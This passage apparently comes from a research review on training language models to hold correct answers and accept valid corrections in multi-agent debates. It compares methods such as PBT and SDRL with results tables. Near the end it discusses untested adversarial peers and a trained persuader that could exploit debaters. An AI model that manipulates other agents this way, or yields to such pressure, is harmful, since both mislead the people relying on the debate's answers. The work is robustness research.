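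The models also differed in how often they gave in before training. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to nearly every misleading peer in DuET-PD, which left plenty of room to improve its resistance without making it stubborn. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 3.9% of its correct answers on AQuA and 6.1% on PopQA, so training could lower those rates only slightly and could easily raise them.

Differences in the data may matter more. Holistic DPO used 48,332 pairs, split almost equally, and replaced the model's bad replies with good ones. PBT also balanced its pairs. Ma and colleagues' joint sets had 1,211 to 1,792 pairs, and in the set for Llama-3.2-3B, pairs for accepting outnumbered pairs for holding by more than four to one. If the pairs came only from cases the model had already handled well, the model was also not trained on its own failures.

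Finally, the tests differ in the clues they give a model. In PBT and DuET-PD, right and wrong peers argue in similar ways, so the model has to rely on which answer seems more plausible. In the test by Ma and colleagues, pressure and evidence are worded differently, so a model may learn to respond to the wording. After training against pressure, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of worked solutions on AQuA fell by 18.3 points when the solutions came as reference notes, but by 53.2 points when the same solutions began with "I think", as the pressure messages did. On EX-FEVER the two falls were about equal, so wording doesn't explain every loss.

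Repeating the joint training with equal numbers of pairs taken from the model's failures would show how much of the trade-off comes from the data. For the results to apply to debates, peers would also need to give reasons for both right and wrong answers, and the model should be able to reason at length before it replies.

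## Transfer to new partners, questions and debate formats

A trained model will rarely meet the conditions it trained under. It may face new questions, new partners or a new debate format, such as one with more participants or rounds. Developers may also want to train a larger model on dialogues that smaller models wrote. Success with one of these changes is weak evidence of success with the others, since a model that handles unfamiliar trivia well may still give in to an unfamiliar peer.

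Two reinforcement-learning projects tested debates among more than two trained models. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on disagreements between their own solutions, a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained some models to propose answers and others to revise them. The table compares what these and earlier projects changed between training and testing.

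| Training | New questions | New partners | New forms of discussion | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT | FARM, StrategyQA | FARM's adversary | Debate without assigned roles | 70B |
| Holistic DPO | Same two datasets | No | No | No |
| GRPO on KAIROS | Separate datasets | No | No | No |
| SDRL | Maths, common sense, medicine, summaries | Mixed teams | 3 to 7 participants, two other formats | No |
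| MADA-RL | Maths benchmarks | No | No | No |

### How speaking order decided PBT's team debates

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They varied the training of the larger model and left the smaller one untrained. The debates had the same turn order and four-turn limit as the training dialogues, but the prompts assigned no roles and gave no advice on handling disagreement. The partner was only partly new, because the same 8B model had helped write the training dialogues.

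In the untrained pair, team accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger 70B model spoke first than when the 8B model did. The two models give their opening answers independently, so the one that spoke first is also the first to respond to its partner, at the third turn. If it adopts its partner's answer, the debate ends before the partner has had to reconsider. The 8B model tended to adopt the 70B model's answer when it spoke first, but the 70B model often switched to the 8B model's wrong answers when the order was reversed.

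The researchers express this order dependence as a share of the gap between the two models before discussion:

order dependence = (accuracy in the better order − accuracy in the worse order) / (70B accuracy alone − 8B accuracy alone)

If the opening model always gave in, the team would score whatever the other model scores alone, and the share would be 100%. It was 82.1% for the untrained pair, 50.8% when the 70B model had accept-only training, and 17.8% when it had PBT. The 17.8% is not quite comparable with the other figures, because the paper links it to a 2.1-point drop below the 70B model's solo accuracy rather than to the difference between the two orders.

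PBT also raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. If these are plain averages of the two orders, the untrained pair scored about 76% in its better order and 67% in its worse one, while the PBT pair scored about 75% and 73%. The improvement would then have come from the worse order.

Low order dependence is not a good result by itself. Accept-only training reduced it but also lowered the team's accuracy, and a pair that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have no order dependence.

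A resist-only 70B partner lowered the team's performance whichever model spoke first. Training had made it less accurate than the 8B model, and it disrupted discussions by always disagreeing and sometimes refusing to answer. Because of these faults, the result doesn't show that firmness itself harms a team. A 70B model that kept its knowledge and never gave in would be as accurate after a debate as it was alone, whichever model spoke first, and the 8B model would often adopt its answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PBT helps by balancing resistance with persuadability or just by making the stronger model firm. A better test would train the 8B model with PBT and leave the 70B model untrained, because the weaker partner has more to gain from accepting corrections.

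### From trivia to commonsense reasoning

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the same kind of pair on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of commonsense reasoning. PBT had used only trivia questions. The discussion format also changed slightly, since the models now reasoned step by step and stated a confidence level with each answer. The table gives accuracy after discussion, averaged over the two partners.

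| 70B model | 8B opens | 70B opens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.5 | 73.2 |
| PBT | 77.7 | 78.5 |

After training, the pair no longer did badly when the stronger model opened, but its best result was no higher. A user who knew which model was stronger could have reached 78.5% with the untrained pair by letting the weaker model open. PBT is more useful when the user doesn't know which model is stronger, or when each model is stronger on some questions.

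The row labels for these results may be wrong, judging by the published solo accuracies. The untrained 70B model scored 74.5% alone in the debates where it spoke second and 73.2% in those where it opened, while the PBT model has the same two figures in reverse. If the labels of the two rows in which the 8B model opens have been swapped, the untrained pair scored 77.7% and 73.2%, and the PBT pair scored 78.5% in both orders. PBT would then have raised the best result by 0.8 points, and the main conclusion would be the same.

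Discussion raised accuracy in every pair, but some of that gain may have come from the extra turns of reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna included a control in which models corrected their own answers without input from peers. On hard MMLU questions, self-correction matched or beat debate for all three models tested. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% at first, 58.8% after debate and 61.0% after self-correction. PBT's team tests have no such control. The comparison between speaking orders is safer, because both orders allowed the same number of turns.

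### Training a large model on small models' dialogues

Training on only 3,554 examples from the smaller models' dialogues improved the 70B model nearly as much as it improved Llama-3.1-8B. Their average scores on the balanced test rose by 16.6 and 17.8 points, respectively.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe this as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The small models only wrote the replies, though, and TriviaQA's reference answers determined which replies were better, so the 70B model didn't have to learn from a weaker model's judgement of what was true. The result shows that a model trained on conversations it did not take part in can learn when to keep or change an answer, and can then apply what it learned using its own greater knowledge.

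This transfer is much weaker evidence about models far more capable than Llama-3.1-70B, which dates from 2024. Such a model would know most of the trivia answers and could dismiss many of the one- or two-sentence arguments without training. The dialogues would therefore give it little practice with its own mistakes, or with peers that argue as well as it does. The test dialogues also came from small models, so they can't show how it would respond to such peers. Training on harder disagreements would require questions that the model sometimes gets wrong and that already have reliable answers.

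### Debates with more than two participants

In SDRL, a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem. The training program selects two of them, then presents one as the model's earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model replies and receives +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It also receives rewards for its original solutions, so it learns to solve problems alone as well as to respond to a peer.

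The more successful version of SDRL pairs solutions that give the two most common answers, in random order so that position gives no clue. Both answers can be wrong, so some training debates may require an answer that neither side has given. The two-peer experiment by Zhou and colleagues did not include this situation, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often it occurs in SDRL training.

They tested the models in groups of five copies. Each copy answered alone, read the other four solutions and answered again. The table shows the accuracy of the group's majority vote before and after the exchange, averaged over four maths benchmarks. The comparison models trained on the same problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but without debates.

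| Model | Training | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Problems only | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| | SDRL | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Problems only | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| | SDRL | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Problems only | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| | SDRL | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Practice with two solutions therefore carried over to groups of five, even though the test prompt was worded differently. With Qwen3-4B, SDRL also scored higher than the comparison model in groups of three (54.4% against 50.5%) and seven (57.1% against 52.7%). It still scored higher when each agent saw only some of its peers, and when a central agent combined everyone's answers. Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, since a shorter SDRL run that used less computation than the comparison model still reached 55.8% with five agents.

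With SDRL, Qwen3-4B's harmful flips fell from 3.3% to 2.2% of answers, and its beneficial flips rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. Dividing harmful flips by the model's solo accuracy and beneficial flips by its solo error rate implies that resistance rose from roughly 94% to 96%, and acceptance from about 11% to 20%. Acceptance probably stays low because often none of the copies has the correct answer to a hard problem.

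These results don't establish that debate is the best use of the trained models. The SDRL version of Qwen3-8B scored 65.0% with a majority vote over many independent solutions, compared with 61.6% with debate. However, the vote used 32 solutions per problem on three of the four benchmarks, while the five debaters wrote only ten in total, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of solutions.

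Longer debates helped at first and then usually made the results worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to agents becoming more alike as they read the same text. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, their vote is worth about as much as the vote of this many independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Further rounds of debate can therefore make each agent slightly more accurate while making the vote less useful. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) found a related problem in models without debate training, including Qwen3.5-9B. Debate gave small accuracy gains over an initial majority vote, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. Counting unanimous errors before and after SDRL would show whether training reduces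 this problem.

On MATH500, which is fairly easy for Qwen3-4B, even the SDRL group lost accuracy in the debate, falling from 87.0% to 85.9%. Wrong solutions were longer than correct ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the longer solutions dominated the discussion. In one debate, agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k). The correct answer is 2k + 2, but as the debate went on, more agents switched to a wrong answer with a longer derivation.

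Pulici and colleagues trained three generators, which propose answers, and three critics, which read those answers and then answer again. All six started from the same model with 1.5 billion parameters. If g is the share of generators that were right, a critic's advantage is 2(1 − g) for a correct answer and −2g for a wrong one, plus a small adjustment for length. Training therefore rewards correct answers most when every generator was wrong and penalizes mistakes most when every generator was right. Accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. The critics had trained on answers from the same generators, so they were not tested with unfamiliar partners. The researchers do not claim that the agents argue with or persuade each other.

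In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train two controllers that choose which peers each debater reads and how much randomness it uses when writing. They leave the debaters' parameters unchanged.

### Mixed teams and questions outside maths

A model's most familiar partners are copies of itself, so Liu and colleagues also tested teams that mixed models of different sizes and training. The test that came closest to pairing an SDRL model with unfamiliar partners combined three SDRL copies of Qwen3-4B with two copies trained only on problems. Debate raised this team's accuracy by 2.9 points, from 54.0% to 56.9%. A mixed team without any SDRL models gained 2.5 points, from 49.9% to 52.4%, so most of the 4.5-point gap between the teams after debate already existed before it.

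The comparison is imperfect because the second team included two Qwen2.5-3B models, which are weaker. Debate added 5.0 points for a team with the same mix of sizes when all five members had SDRL training. SDRL may work best when every model in the debate has been trained with it, which would limit its use among models from different developers. Replacing one member at a time with an SDRL-trained version would test this.

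The SDRL models had trained only on maths, but they also did better than models trained without debates on four sets of multiple-choice questions from other areas. Their average accuracy after debate was 73.8%, compared with 70.7%. About two thirds of this improvement came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's preferences between two chatbot replies, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.9%. If the test offered only those two replies, guessing would have scored 50%. On the other three sets, which cover common sense and medicine, the average improvement was 1.4 points. Across the four sets, debate itself raised the SDRL models' accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowered the other models' accuracy by 1.2, so the training mainly kept debate from reducing accuracy.

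Training did not make debate useful for summarizing news articles. After two rounds of debate, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary had fallen from 36.0 to 32.9 for SDRL and from 35.8 to 32.8 for the comparison model. A good summary may share few words with the reference, so the drop is weak evidence that quality fell. The score also doesn't measure resistance or acceptance, because a summary is not simply right or wrong.

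### Opponents and questions still untested

No published test appears to have put a PBT or SDRL model in a debate with a peer that deliberately misleads the group and adapts its case to the replies. FARM's adversary argues for false answers, but only in one-on-one conversations with the model. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) offers a suitable starting point for such a test. In its debates, one participant receives a plausible wrong answer and is told to defend it without hedging, under the same length limit as everyone else.

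A model trained to persuade would be a harder opponent. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewarded a persuader for how its messages changed the listener's internal beliefs, and the persuader's skill carried over to listeners it had not trained with. PBT seems to teach models to compare answers, and such a persuader could learn to exploit this by making a wrong answer look more plausible.

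Success against one opponent would not guarantee success in a group. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared untrained models facing one adversary alone with the same models in a group of ten that included one adversary. GPT-OSS-120B privately favoured the false answer 37.4 points more often when it faced the adversary alone, whereas Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite favoured it more often in the group. The comparison used only 30 questions per model, but it shows why researchers would need to test a trained debater in both settings.

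How a partner is described also matters. Soffer and colleagues found that untrained models follow a wrong majority less often when its members are described as belonging to another group, even if the groups are only called "Blue" and "Green". SDRL's training prompt always calls the peer "another agent", and it is unknown whether the learned behaviour would persist if the label changed.

PBT's team tests also don't pair a trained model with a stronger partner or with another trained model. A model that has learned to resist pressure from an 8B partner might be too slow to accept corrections from a stronger one, and two PBT models might defend their answers until the turns run out.

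Questions with no agreed answer are a larger gap, because SDRL, like the earlier methods, can train only on questions with a known answer. When two models discuss whether a city should ban cars from its centre, for example, there is no reference answer to show which changes of mind are harmful and which are beneficial, so resistance and acceptance are undefined.

Researchers could still measure order dependence on such questions by swapping the speakers and counting how often the pair's conclusion changes. They could also reuse the matched valid and flawed arguments proposed earlier. A model trained on trivia might reach the same conclusions after the swap but respond to flawed arguments just as it does to valid ones, which would mean it had learned to hold a position without learning to judge arguments against it.
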